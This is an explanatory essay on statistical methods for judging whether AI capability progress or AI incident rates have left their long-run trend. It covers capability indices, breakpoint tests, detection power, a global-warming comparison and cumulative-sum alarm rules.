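# Telling whether AI progress or AI incidents have left their long-run trend

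## What counts as a departure from trend, and which records exist

Researchers keep records of how capable the best AI systems are and how often AI systems cause harm. Most of these records cover only a few years. To judge whether AI progress or AI incidents have left their long-run trend, an analyst compares the latest entries with the trend in earlier ones and decides whether the difference is too large to be noise.

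The current case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying the internal data of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a passage reprinted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

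If AI capability rises twice as fast as forecasters assumed, a level they expected in two years arrives in one. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, therefore advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than its latest point. Safety rules also depend on whether progress has left its trend. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the speed of acceleration determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing those risks, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, according to her post quoted in the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement,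 AI systems building better AI systems).

### A jump and a lasting acceleration

A baseline is a trend or rate fitted to an earlier period, which an analyst compares with recent data. A departure is a difference between the two that is larger than ordinary scatter around the baseline and uncertainty in the baseline would produce. A rising series can depart from its baseline in two basic ways, and a small made-up example shows why they are hard to tell apart.

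Suppose an index has been rising 15 points a year, or 5 points between readings taken every four months. It stands at 100 when it departs from that trend, through either a slope change or a level shift. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress, here to 30 points a year. A level shift is a single jump, here of 8 points, after which the index goes back to rising 15 points a year.

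| Months after the change | Baseline (15 a year) | Slope change (30 a year) | Level shift (8 points, then 15 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 105 | 110 | 113 |
| 8 | 110 | 120 | 118 |
| 12 | 115 | 130 | 123 |
| 16 | 120 | 140 | 128 |

Month 0 is the breakpoint, the date at which the trend changes level or slope. The slope ratio, the rate of progress after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it, is 2 for the slope change and 1 for the level shift. But the level shift is only 3 points ahead at month 4, and the slope change is only 2 points ahead at month 8. Real scores are not precise enough to distinguish two series this close. In the best-known public index of AI capability, the margin of error for a recent top model is about 3 points either way.

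By month 8 both series are 8 to 10 points above the baseline, so an observer could fairly announce a departure, but could not tell until about month 12 whether progress had sped up or only jumped. That wait is a detection delay, the time between a real change and the moment the data can show it. A test's power is the chance that it detects a change of a given size when the change is real. With one or two readings after the breakpoint, the power to distinguish a jump from an acceleration is low. The cumulative excess is the running total of how far observations have exceeded the baseline (a cumulative deficit if they fall short). After a year it reaches 30 points for the slope change and 24 for the level shift. Both totals are far from zero, but they are fairly close to each other, so they are of limited help in telling the two changes apart.

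Analysts faced this problem in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered several explanations. One was that Mythos was about five times larger, as its roughly fivefold higher price suggested. If so, Anthropic had brought future capabilities forward and could not keep up the pace, which would be a level shift. Another was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast, which would be a slope change. Todd thought the larger model was one of the two most likely explanations and doubted the productivity explanation, but he ruled out neither.

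### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single score for each model from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). No single benchmark could cover the whole period, because the oldest models score near zero on any test hard enough for the newest. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using models that took several tests to place easy and hard tests on the same scale. A point on this scale has no natural meaning, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

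Epoch AI publishes scores for models released since February 2023. The relevant trend is the frontier, the line through the models that scored higher than every earlier model. There are eighteen such models among well over a hundred releases, from GPT-4 in March 2023, which scored 126.2, to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which scored 162.5. Some set records by small margins. Claude Fable 5, for example, beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, while the 90% interval around each score is about 6 points wide.

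Anthropic maintains its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes models it has not released. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from the AECI.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in a unit that outsiders find easier to grasp, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it hires professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the model's chance of success at any task length.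 The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR finds the 80% horizon in the same way.

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long a model can run unattended. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

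This record begins with GPT-2 in 2019, four years before the ECI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that it can go back this far because METR combined tasks that take a person a few seconds with tasks that take a working day, and measured difficulty by how long a person needs. It still covers few models. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* counts 26 evaluated models up to April 2026, and the frontier includes only those that outperformed every earlier one. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

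Time horizons grow by multiplication, and that is why charts of them use a logarithmic scale. The doubling time is the time a horizon takes to double. METR first estimated it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Steady doubling takes a horizon of one hour to two, four, eight and sixteen. On an ordinary axis the early steps disappear along the bottom of the chart and the curve seems to explode at its right-hand edge, whether or not the rate has changed. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, so steady doubling becomes a straight line and a change of rate becomes a bend. If H₀ is the horizon at the start and D the doubling time, then

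H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D), and therefore log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/D.

The slope of the line is 1/D, where D is the doubling time. If the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.5, the slope ratio is 2, and growth over a year rises from a factor of about 3.3 to about 11. The ECI needs no such conversion. The forum writer dprkay points out in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that a straight-line rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon.

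### Incident records

An incident record is a list of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, compiled from press reports, company disclosures, or reports required by a regulator. Each of the 2026 hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents, which The Indian Express cites as background to METR's investigation, would be one entry. The unit is a count per month or year, and the baseline is an earlier rate of incidents. A higher count alone cannot show that systems have become more dangerous, because the count also depends on exposure, which is how much the systems were used (in miles, sessions, or agent-hours). If incidents double in a year while sessions quadruple, the rate per session has halved. Outsiders often know the mileage of driverless cars but rarely know how much a chatbot or coding agent is used.

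### Records that change as they grow

All these records are non-stationary, meaning that their average, their spread or the way people measure them changes over time. Rolls of a single die are stationary, so old rolls are a good guide to new ones and a longer record is always better. Old entries in an AI record may be a poor guide to new ones because conditions or measurement methods have changed since.

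The pace of AI progress can change when developers find new training methods or buy more computing power. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and the top ECI scores have risen faster since. A trend fitted to earlier years may describe them accurately but still be a poor guide to what developers do now.

A change in how something is measured can look like a change in the thing itself. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it found the trend "somewhat sensitive" to the mix of tasks. It did not re-estimate the models from before 2023, so nobody can directly compare the growth rates of the old and new editions over the full period. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. This lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's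 *METR Benchmarking*, although the model had not changed. Incident counts have the same problem, since a new law requiring companies to report incidents could double the count even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

Benchmark designers write harder tests because models have improved, and developers train their models with existing tests in mind. dprkay suspects that this feedback loop may bias capability scores towards straight lines, which would hide a real acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as also getting harder to measure. It is METR's update on public models, published two weeks after the Anthropic report.

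### Three choices behind any verdict

To say whether a record has left its trend, an analyst has to choose a baseline period, a shape for the trend, and a date for the suspected change. Eighteen data points constrain these choices only loosely.

The choice of baseline period can determine whether a later rate counts as a departure from trend. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the ECI frontier rose 3.8 points, or 3 points a year. Measured from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to the same end point, the rate is above 11 points a year, because the frontier had hardly moved in the eleven months after GPT-4. A later rate of 14 points a year is nearly five times as fast as the first baseline but only about a quarter faster than the second. Four months is too short a window for careful analysis, but METR's baseline for Anthropic is only nineteen months long, from March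 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more exceptional than it is.

Whether a change counts as a departure also depends on whose record supplies the baseline. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's report by splitting the ECI by developer. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, which sped up the industry's frontier too, while progress in Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The recent pace is double Anthropic's own earlier pace, but a much smaller change from the pace of the industry's frontier since 2024. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's speedup is just the same advance in training methods reaching a second company late.

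A steady upward curve departs from a straight-line baseline, but a baseline that already steepens can fit the same data. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several candidate curves to four capability measures and compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit. Three of the four measures showed acceleration. The candidates should also include a jump. METR's analysis of Anthropic is evidence against a jump alone, but when dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the slope ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.63. dprkay drew those lines informally, with the help of an AI model and without error margins. Still, they suggest that a fair part of the 1.9 may depend on leaving the jump out.

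The made-up index shows how the choice of date affects the slope ratio. Suppose its readings are 85, 90, 95 and 100 up to the true breakpoint and 110, 120 and 130 after it. Each period's slope is measured from its first reading to its last, and the reading at the chosen date counts in both periods. The correct date gives a ratio of 2. A date four months too early mixes slow progress into the later period and gives 1.75, while a date four months too late mixes fast progress into the baseline and gives 1.6. Both mistakes understate the change. Searching for the date with the sharpest contrast can overstate it, because a noisy record will contain such a date even if nothing has changed.

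Statistical theory gives the number of readings needed to distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration. Anyone can refit the trend in the public capability records using another period or shape, but those records cover only the models that developers let outsiders test. An investigator inside a company can also see unreleased models and inputs such as training compute, which can help explain why progress changed, but the public has to take much of the result on trust. Anthropic, for example, redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Incident counts cover actual harm, but the exposure is usually unknown. Where it is known, as with crash rates for driverless cars, the conclusions can be much firmer. Past forecasts provide a record of how well people judged what a few new points meant before later ones arrived.

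## What statistical tests can detect from a few data points

To test whether progress has changed pace, analysts usually fit a line with a bend and check whether the bend is larger than chance would produce. Economists developed most of these tests. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) applies them to productivity in American manufacturing, and climate scientists now use them on global temperature. The temperature record is far longer than any record of AI progress, yet specialists still disagree about whether warming has recently sped up.

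### A line with a bend in it

The simplest model of a slope change is the broken line:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + error

Here y is the score at time t, a is the level at time zero, b is the rate of progress before the change, and τ (tau) is the breakpoint. The term max(0, t − τ) is zero until the breakpoint and then equals the time since the breakpoint, so c affects the slope only after τ. The later rate is b + c, and the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. In the previous section's made-up index, b and c were both 15 points a year, so the ratio was 2. The error is whatever the line leaves out, including noise in the benchmark scores and real differences between releases.

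The two halves of this line meet at τ, so the model cannot represent a jump. To allow for one, an analyst can add a term that is zero before τ and a constant d after it. If c still differs clearly from zero once d accounts for any jump, the record shows a change in slope and not just in level. But Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, fitted both kinds of line to temperature records and warn that lines free to jump tend to exaggerate changes of trend. When the two pieces do not have to meet, each can tilt to follow its own noise.

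### Testing a date chosen in advance

The test is easy if the analyst knows τ before looking at the scores. *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (Chow, 1960) describes how to test whether new observations belong to the same line as the old ones. The analyst fits one line to the whole record, then a separate line to each period, and compares the squared distances between the points and the lines. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst tests whether the improvement is larger than the extra parameters would produce by chance.

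For the broken line, the test statistic is the estimate of c divided by its standard error, the typical size of the error in that estimate. If nothing has changed, this ratio is beyond about 2 in either direction less than 5% of the time. Beaulieu and colleagues give an exact threshold of 2.007 for the 54 yearly temperatures from 1970 to 2023.

Chow's framework also covers a single new observation. The analyst extends the old trend line and checks whether the next value falls within the predicted range. This can reveal a departure immediately, but one point is not enough to distinguish a slope change from a jump or a fluke. When Beaulieu and colleagues predicted the 2023 temperature from data up to 2022, the actual value was in the 99th percentile of the prediction in all four datasets, yet they found no detectable change in the trend. Claude Mythos Preview was a similar single observation.

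The date of the suspected break has to be chosen without using the scores. For the public capability index, the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 looks like a good candidate, but it is not fully independent of the data, since people single out that month partly because scores rose faster after it.

### What searching for the date costs

People usually notice what looks like a bend in a chart and then test for a change in trend at that date. That amounts to searching every date on the chart. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

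*Structural Breaks in Time Series*, a review by Casini and Perron (2018), describes a remedy that the economist Richard Quandt suggested in 1960. The analyst calculates the test statistic at every permitted date, keeps the largest, and compares it with the largest values that chance alone would produce. Donald Andrews worked out the critical values for this comparison in 1993. The table below uses the corrected values from Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. They apply at the 5% level when only one coefficient can change.

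| Dates searched | Critical value | Its square root, comparable to the "about 2" above |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the record only | 3.79 | 1.95 |
| Middle 40% | 7.47 | 2.73 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 2.95 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 3.12 |

An analyst who searches the middle 70% of a record but keeps the 3.79 threshold will raise false alarms well over 10% of the time, because even the 10% critical value for that search is 7.12.

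These numbers do not apply directly to an AI trend. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) points out that Andrews assumed explanatory variables whose behaviour stays the same over time, whereas the calendar date always rises. Beaulieu and colleagues therefore simulated their own threshold. They generated 100,000 artificial temperature series with a steady trend and realistic noise, then calculated the test statistic for the strongest breakpoint in each. Only 5% of the series exceeded 3.108, which became the threshold, compared with 2.007 for a date fixed in advance. An AI record would need a simulation with its own number and spacing of releases.

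Searches also leave out the ends of the record, because a line through the last two or three points can have almost any slope. Casini and Perron note that tests without this exclusion exist but usually perform poorly in samples of realistic size. The ECI frontier from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 spans 39 months. A search of the middle 70% could not place a breakpoint in roughly the last six months, after December 2025, which is the period policymakers care about most.

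A record may contain more than one break, and for AI, analysts have proposed one in 2024 and another in late 2025. In *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, Bai and Perron (1995) choose all the break dates together to minimize the sum of squared distances from the fitted lines, then test for one more break. According to Casini and Perron, a test designed for one break can lose much of its power when there are two. They recommend first testing for any number of breaks up to a limit, then counting them. With eighteen frontier models and two breaks, each stretch would have six points on average.

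### Choosing between a jump and a bend

Rejecting a steady line leaves open what should replace it. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) compares whole models by how well they fit, with a penalty for complexity:

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln N

L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted model. N is the number of observations, and p is the number of estimated quantities. Analysts choose the model with the lowest BIC. Adding a bend at an unknown date adds two quantities, c and τ, which increases the BIC penalty by 2 ln 18, or about 5.8, in a record of eighteen points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the bend has to reduce the sum of squared distances by about 27% to lower the BIC. In a record of 54 points, a 14% reduction is enough.

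BIC penalises a jump at an unknown date as much as a bend, because both add a size and a date, so it selects whichever fits the points more closely. When the two fit almost equally well, as in the made-up index, a single noisy score could decide which is selected. BIC also ranks only the models that someone has thought to include, as does Epoch AI's comparison of candidate curves. Casini and Perron report simulations in which testing for one more break at a time was better at counting breaks than criteria like BIC, although it sometimes stopped too early.

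### How large a change eight releases can show

Suppose a developer's models scatter around their trend with a standard deviation σ of 1.5 points, and the baseline is 15 points a year. These inputs are invented, but the scatter is realistic: the 90% interval around a recent ECI score implies a measurement error of about 1.8 points. The standard error of a fitted slope is

σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is each release date in years and t̄ is the average date. Because the formula squares each distance from the average date, spreading releases over a longer period helps more than adding releases to a short one. Eight releases spaced evenly over a year have a sum of 0.86, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points a year. Four releases over half a year have a sum of only 0.14 and a standard error of about 4.0.

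If the analyst knew the baseline exactly, an estimated increase would be statistically significant at 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.2 points a year with the full year of releases and 7.9 with the half year. A test would miss true increases of exactly those sizes half the time, because noise is as likely to push the estimate below the threshold as above it. A true increase must be about 2.8 standard errors for the test to detect it 80% of the time. That means a rise from 15 points a year to between 19 and 20 with the full year of releases, or to about 26 with the half year.

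The baseline slope also has an error. With ten releases over eighteen months, about the length of METR's baseline for Anthropic, its standard error would be 1.0. The squares of independent errors add, so the standard error of the change in slope is √(1.6² + 1.0²), or 1.9, for the full year and about 4.1 for the half year. The table gives the results in points a year. The last two rows, for dates found by searching, are rough because they use a threshold of 3.1 standard errors taken from the temperature study.

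| | Eight releases over a year | Four releases over half a year |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the recent slope | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Standard error of the change in slope | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Smallest significant increase, date fixed in advance | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| Increase detected 80% of the time, date fixed in advance | 5.3 | 11.6 |
| Smallest significant increase, date found by searching | 5.9 | 12.8 |
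| Increase detected 80% of the time, date found by searching | 7.5 | 16.3 |

Doubling the pace adds 15 points a year. The test would almost certainly detect this from the full year of releases, even after a search for the date of the change. From the half year, it would detect the doubling about 95% of the time with a date fixed in advance and about 70% of the time after a search. Smaller accelerations are much harder to detect. If progress sped up by a quarter, the test would detect it half the time from the full year and about one time in seven from the half year.

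Real tests would do somewhat worse. The analyst has to estimate the scatter from the same few releases, which raises the fixed-date threshold from 1.96 to a little over 2.1. The calculation also assumes that each release's error is independent of the last, but successive models from one developer share code, training data and methods. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error of a slope in a long record is about 1.7 times what the formula gives. When Beaulieu and colleagues reran their analysis of one temperature record as if the errors were independent, which they were not, they found several spurious changes after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012.

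### When chance movements accumulate

In the broken-line model, luck is temporary, so after an unusually good AI model lands above the trend, the next one falls back towards it. In a random walk with drift, each value equals the previous value plus an average step (the drift) and a random amount, so a lucky step raises every later value too. AI progress probably has elements of both. A better training method carries over to the next model, while an error in scoring one model does not.

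The choice between the two descriptions changes what a short record can show. In a random walk, the best estimate of the slope is the last value minus the first, divided by the time between them. Its standard error is s/√T, where T is the length of the record in years and s is the standard deviation of the random movement over one year. If s is 4 points, roughly what seven steps a year produce when the random part of each has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the slope is 4.0 points per year for a one-year record, 5.7 for a half-year record and 3.3 for the eighteen-month baseline. The standard error of the change in slope from the baseline is then 5.2 points per year for the one-year record and 6.5 for the half-year record.

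Under the random-walk model, a test for a change at a date fixed in advance would detect a doubling from 15 to 30 points a year about 83% of the time after a year and 63% of the time after six months. If the test has to search the data for the date, those chances fall to about 42% and 21%. More releases within the same year would not help, because the estimate uses only the first and last values. It would take about six years of data to match the slope error of 1.6 that the steady-line model gave after one year.

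It is hard to tell from the data which description is right. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that the standard tests misclassify a trend with one break as a random walk. These tests assume a random walk and reject it only if the data keep returning to a single straight line. When the real trend has a break, the data spend long stretches on one side of any single line, as they would if random shocks had accumulated. Perron proved that the problem would remain even with unlimited data.

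Perron then retested fourteen American economic series, allowing for one sudden change of level at the crash of 1929. The test now rejected a random walk for eleven of them. It also rejected one for output after the Second World War, once he allowed the growth rate to change at the oil shock of 1973. But Perron chose both dates knowing what had happened to the economy, which made the breaks look more convincing than if he had searched for them without that knowledge. *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock, and the Unit-Root* (1990) addressed this problem by treating the break date as unknown.

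It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see a bend where there is none, because a random walk often wanders fast for a while and then slowly. Casini and Perron describe tests for a slope change that work whether the data follow a steady trend with temporary errors or a random walk. One test takes a weighted average of two statistics, each suited to one of these cases. The theory behind these tests assumes long records, so with eighteen points an analyst should report the result under both assumptions. A claim of acceleration is much stronger if it holds even when the data are treated as a random walk.

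### Why record-setting models are not independent points

Charts of the AI frontier show only record-setters, and this selection breaks the assumptions behind all the calculations above.

A model that sets a record often does so partly because measurement error raised its score. Suppose several equally capable models come out in the same quarter and each score has a measurement error of 1.5 points. On average, the highest score overstates the models' true ability by about 0.8 points if there are two models and by about 2.1 points if there are eight. If developers went from two releases a quarter to eight, the measured frontier would rise by about 1.3 points even if no model were more capable than before.

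An inflated record also delays the next one, because later models must beat the overestimated score to enter the series. The resulting gap, perhaps followed by a run of closely spaced records, can look on a chart like a pause and then an acceleration. The flat stretch of the ECI frontier after GPT-4 may be partly due to this effect, although a real lull would look the same.

A slowdown is harder to see than a speedup in a series that includes only record-setting models. If progress stalls, no new points appear, and a line fitted to the existing points keeps its old slope. The stall becomes visible only when someone counts the months since the last record.

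Analysts can avoid some of these problems by fitting the trend to all comparable releases, such as each developer's main model in each generation. To study only the frontier, they can simulate many histories in which AI progress stays on a steady trend, with realistic release dates and measurement errors, keep only the record-setting models in each, and see how often a bend as sharp as the observed one appears. Because ECI scores rest on shared benchmarks, an error in one benchmark's estimated difficulty can shift several models' scores at once, and the simulation should include these shared errors.

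### Has global warming sped up?

The global temperature record illustrates these difficulties. It has yearly values since the nineteenth century, and several independent teams maintain it. The hottest year on record at the time, 2023, set off a debate about whether warming had entered a surge. Beaulieu and colleagues used BIC to look for breakpoints in four datasets. They found one between 1963 and 1973, depending on the dataset and the type of line, but none of their main fits showed a later one.

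In HadCRUT, a British temperature dataset, the sharpest change in the warming rate since 1970 came at 2012. Temperatures rose 0.019°C a year up to then and 0.029°C a year from 2013 to 2023, an increase of 53%. The change divided by its standard error was 1.53, well below the 3.108 required when searching for the date of a change, and also below the 2.007 required for a date fixed in advance. The warming rate would have had to rise by 107% for the change to be detectable after only eleven years. Across all the datasets and dates considered, the smallest detectable increase in the warming rate as of 2024 was 55%.

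A surge in warming can take many years to detect. If one began in 2010, it would have needed to raise the warming rate by 84% to be detectable in data up to 2024. With data up to 2030, a 58% increase would be enough, and with data up to 2040, 39%. A surge that began in 2015 would have needed to raise the rate by 133% to be detectable by 2024, because only nine years of data came after it.

Beaulieu and colleagues write that a surge in warming may have been too small or too recent to detect. Their test needed a 107% increase to find one, so it could barely distinguish a 53% increase from none. A press release from UC Santa Cruz (2024), where Beaulieu works, overstated this result when it described warming as continuing "at a statistically steady rate". It would be easy to make the same mistake with AI, so an analyst who finds no significant acceleration should also report how large an acceleration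 the test could have detected.

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, used the same breakpoint method and added 2024, which was even hotter. The unadjusted data still did not show a change in trend with 95% confidence. They then estimated and removed the effects of El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. To do this, they drew a smooth curve through the temperatures and related the deviations from it to separate measurements of the three causes, allowing for delays. They subtracted the estimated effects, drew a new curve through the adjusted temperatures, and repeated the process until the estimates settled.

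In the adjusted data, all five datasets showed a breakpoint in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence. The warming rate after the breakpoint was between 0.34 and 0.42°C a decade, compared with an average of about 0.2°C a decade since the 1970s. The ratio of the two slopes is roughly 2, close to METR's figure for Anthropic. Most of the gain in confidence came from reducing the noise, but without the last two years, 2023 and 2024, only two of the five datasets reached 95%.

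Foster and Rahmstorf also fitted a smooth curve that steepens gradually, and it fit the data better than the straight line with over 98% confidence. But the curve gives a current rate of only 0.25 to 0.29°C a decade. They point out that the curve and the broken line cannot both be right, and that rejecting steady warming does not confirm either. They prefer the broken line for estimating the current rate because it agrees better with straight lines fitted to successive ten-year windows. For AI, too, the choice between a curve and a broken line changes the prediction for next year.

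Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers Foster and Rahmstorf's methods generally sound but objects that their tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact. Nobody knows precisely how much warmth El Niño added in a given year, and that uncertainty should lower the stated confidence. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that some of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024 may remain in their data. Robert Lund, a statistician who co-wrote the 2024 study, was less sure than they were that warming had sped up, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

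Other evidence favours an acceleration in warming. In the climate models that Lenssen examined, the average warming rate was about two-thirds higher in 2013–2025 than in the previous thirteen years, although individual simulations varied so much that the ranges for the two periods overlapped. A second measure of the same process that fluctuates less can settle a question sooner than more years of noisy data. A scientist responding to the 2024 study through the Science Media Centre noted that satellite and ocean measurements, which vary less from year to year, already showed the Earth's heating rate increasing.

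### Removing known causes from an AI record

The equivalent for AI would be to subtract the effect of anything that moved a model's score without changing the underlying pace of progress. Every standard error in the eight-release example is proportional to the scatter σ, so halving the scatter would halve the smallest detectable change. Four releases over half a year could then be enough to detect a doubling almost every time, even after a search.

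Changes in measurement are the safest effects to remove. An analyst can eliminate effects like that of METR's curve-fitting correction by scoring all models on the same tasks with the same method. Testers can also, in principle, remove differences in how much computation models may use to answer a question by running every model at comparable settings.

Model size is harder to adjust for. An analyst may suspect that the size of Mythos caused a one-time jump, but outsiders can only infer that size from the price. Foster and Rahmstorf could use published measurements of three causes of short-term temperature change, and they had 75 years of monthly temperatures, about 900 values, to estimate the effect and delay of each cause. With eighteen frontier models, estimating even two or three such effects would use up much of the information needed to estimate the slope.

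El Niño comes and goes, so subtracting its effect leaves the long-run warming in place. But developers' computing power keeps growing and is one of the main reasons that models improve, so subtracting its whole effect would remove much of the trend. The test would then show whether developers are getting more capability from the same amount of computing. To test whether progress as a whole has sped up, the analyst should subtract only unusual spikes in model size around the normal growth, and must decide what counts as normal before seeing how the choice affects the slope ratio. Lenssen's objection applies more strongly here because the effect of size on scores is far less certain than the effect of El Niño on temperature. An analyst could repeat the test over the full range of plausible adjustments and report how often the acceleration remains.

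## Adding up the shortfall or excess over time

One year with few incidents, or one AI model slightly above trend, is weak evidence of change, but many small differences in the same direction can be strong evidence. The simplest way to combine them is to add them up. Factories have used such running totals since the 1950s to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment, and researchers have used them to study whether large wars became rarer after 1945.

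### When a rate of two a year halves

Suppose a rare kind of event has long happened twice a year on average, and the true rate then falls to once a year. An analyst finds the cumulative deficit by subtracting each year's count from the baseline of 2 and adding the result to a running total. The table shows this calculation for eight years of invented data after the change.

| Year | Events | Shortfall that year | Cumulative deficit | Deficit needed to rule out chance |
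|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7.8 |

The last column comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so over T years the baseline predicts 2T events with a standard deviation of √(2T). The total excess or shortfall would be more than 1.96 × √(2T) from zero by chance only about 5% of the time.

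The expected deficit grows by one event a year, so after T years it is T. The chance spread grows more slowly, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The two meet when

T = 1.96 × √(2T), which gives T = 2 × 1.96² ≈ 7.7 years.

Even then, the chance of detection is about 50%, and it takes about 13 years to reach 80%. Changes are detectable much sooner when events are common. If the rate fell from 20 a year to 10, the deficit would reach the threshold in about nine months. A rise is also easier to detect than a fall by the same factor. A doubling from 2 a year to 4 adds two events a year, so the excess reaches the threshold in 1.9 years.

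These waits apply only if the analyst knows the old rate exactly. If the baseline comes from ten years of records, or about twenty events, the wait to detect a halved rate grows from 7.7 years to about 12.5. The threshold is also meant for a single check at a date fixed in advance. Someone who checks the total every year for ten years, and announces a change the first time it crosses the threshold, has about a 19% chance of raising a false alarm.

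### Page's alarm rule

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a rule for checking after every observation. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. To watch for a rise, the analyst calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Here x(t) is the latest observation and m is the baseline. The allowance k, usually half the size of the change the analyst wants to catch, makes the total tend to fall when nothing has changed. The total also never drops below zero, so a long quiet period cannot build up a reserve that hides a later rise. A second total with the signs reversed watches for a fall.

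Older control charts compared only the latest observation with its expected range. Bourazas explains in lecture slides on quality control that this works for large, abrupt changes but ignores recent history, which reveals small, persistent ones. The table compares the methods for observations that follow a bell curve, with k set to half a standard deviation and checks for both increases and decreases.

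| Rule | Average observations between false alarms | Average observations needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation beyond 3 standard deviations | 370 | 44 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 standard deviations | 168 | 8 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 standard deviations | 465 | 10 |

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. If the analyst knows how the observations behave before and after the change, no rule with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay than this one. Eight observations is still a long wait for AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index frontier had eighteen records in 39 months, and at that pace eight would take about a year and a half.

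Page's rule needs a baseline known in advance. In 1975, Brown, Durbin and Evans adapted the running total to a trend line that the analyst estimates as points are added. The analyst fits a line to the first few points, predicts the next one, and divides the prediction error by its standard deviation. The analyst then refits the line with the new point included and repeats the process. If the trend is steady, these errors are independent and their running total stays near zero. The analyst rejects a steady trend if the total crosses either of two limits that widen over time.

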